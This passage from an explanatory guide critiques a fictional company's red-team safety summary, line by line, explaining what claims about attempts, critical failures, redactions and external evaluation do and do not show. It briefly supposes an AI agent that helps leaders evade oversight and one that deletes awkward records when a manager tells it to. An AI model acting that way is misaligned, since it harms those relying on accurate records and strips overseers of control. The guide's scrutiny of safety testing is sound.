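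Planted failures also measure detection only within the categories tested. Suppose Tarnside, the fictional developer from earlier, plants ten failures across its eight tested categories and its team finds eight. The measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If nobody tests for political bias, this result gives no reason to lower the estimated risk of political bias.

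### Reading a clean report

Tarnside's red team completes a review under the company's first mandate, which did not cover political bias or agents that help leaders evade oversight. The company publishes the seven-line summary below, shown with comments.

> The red team has completed a comprehensive safety review of Tarnside Assistant 4.

The reader learns from the report that a review took place and what the product is called. The word "comprehensive" is uninformative without a list of what the team examined. The reader also can't tell whether the review included the image generator and the office agent, or whether the team tested the final version.

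> Over two weeks, testers made 9,600 attempts across eight categories of harm, including weapons, fraud and child safety.

This is the most informative line, but it leaves five categories unnamed and omits the number of attempts in each. If the team divided the attempts equally, each category got 1,200. If those attempts were independent and none succeeded, a failure rate above about one in 400 is unlikely. The testers would probably have missed a much rarer failure.

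> They found no critical failures.

Someone had to decide which failures counted as critical, and under this mandate the Head of Product agrees to the final text. A line reporting no critical failures therefore shows only that no failure was still labelled critical when the report was published.

> Engineers have resolved all 14 moderate issues.

The testers found something and the company responded. But "resolved" could mean that engineers fixed a flaw or that managers accepted it, and the report doesn't mention a second test. Nothing in the report suggests that any finding delayed the launch or changed the product's design.

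> An external evaluator reviewed the findings and agreed with the overall conclusion.

The evaluator may have tested the product or only read the team's report. Without the evaluator's own text, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator agreed with the company's reasoning or accepted the conclusion for other reasons, as METR did in May 2026.

> Tarnside has removed some details for security reasons.

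The company chose the redactions, and no outsider has commented on them. The missing text might be instructions for an attack, which the company should keep secret, or an entire category of results. Marking each cut where it occurs would help readers tell the difference.

> Preview customers have reported no serious incidents, and the product is ready for release.

Customers report only what they notice and want to disclose. A manager who used the agent to delete awkward records would be unlikely to report that it had followed the instruction. Calling the product ready is a business decision, and the summary contains no argument for it.

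A director can reasonably conclude that common types of failure in the tested categories are probably rare when customers use the product with its filters on. If the two omitted categories are as risky as in the earlier calculation, the chance that a serious failure remains is about 41%. Before voting on the release, the director should ask for the mandate, the number of attempts in each category and the evaluator's full report.
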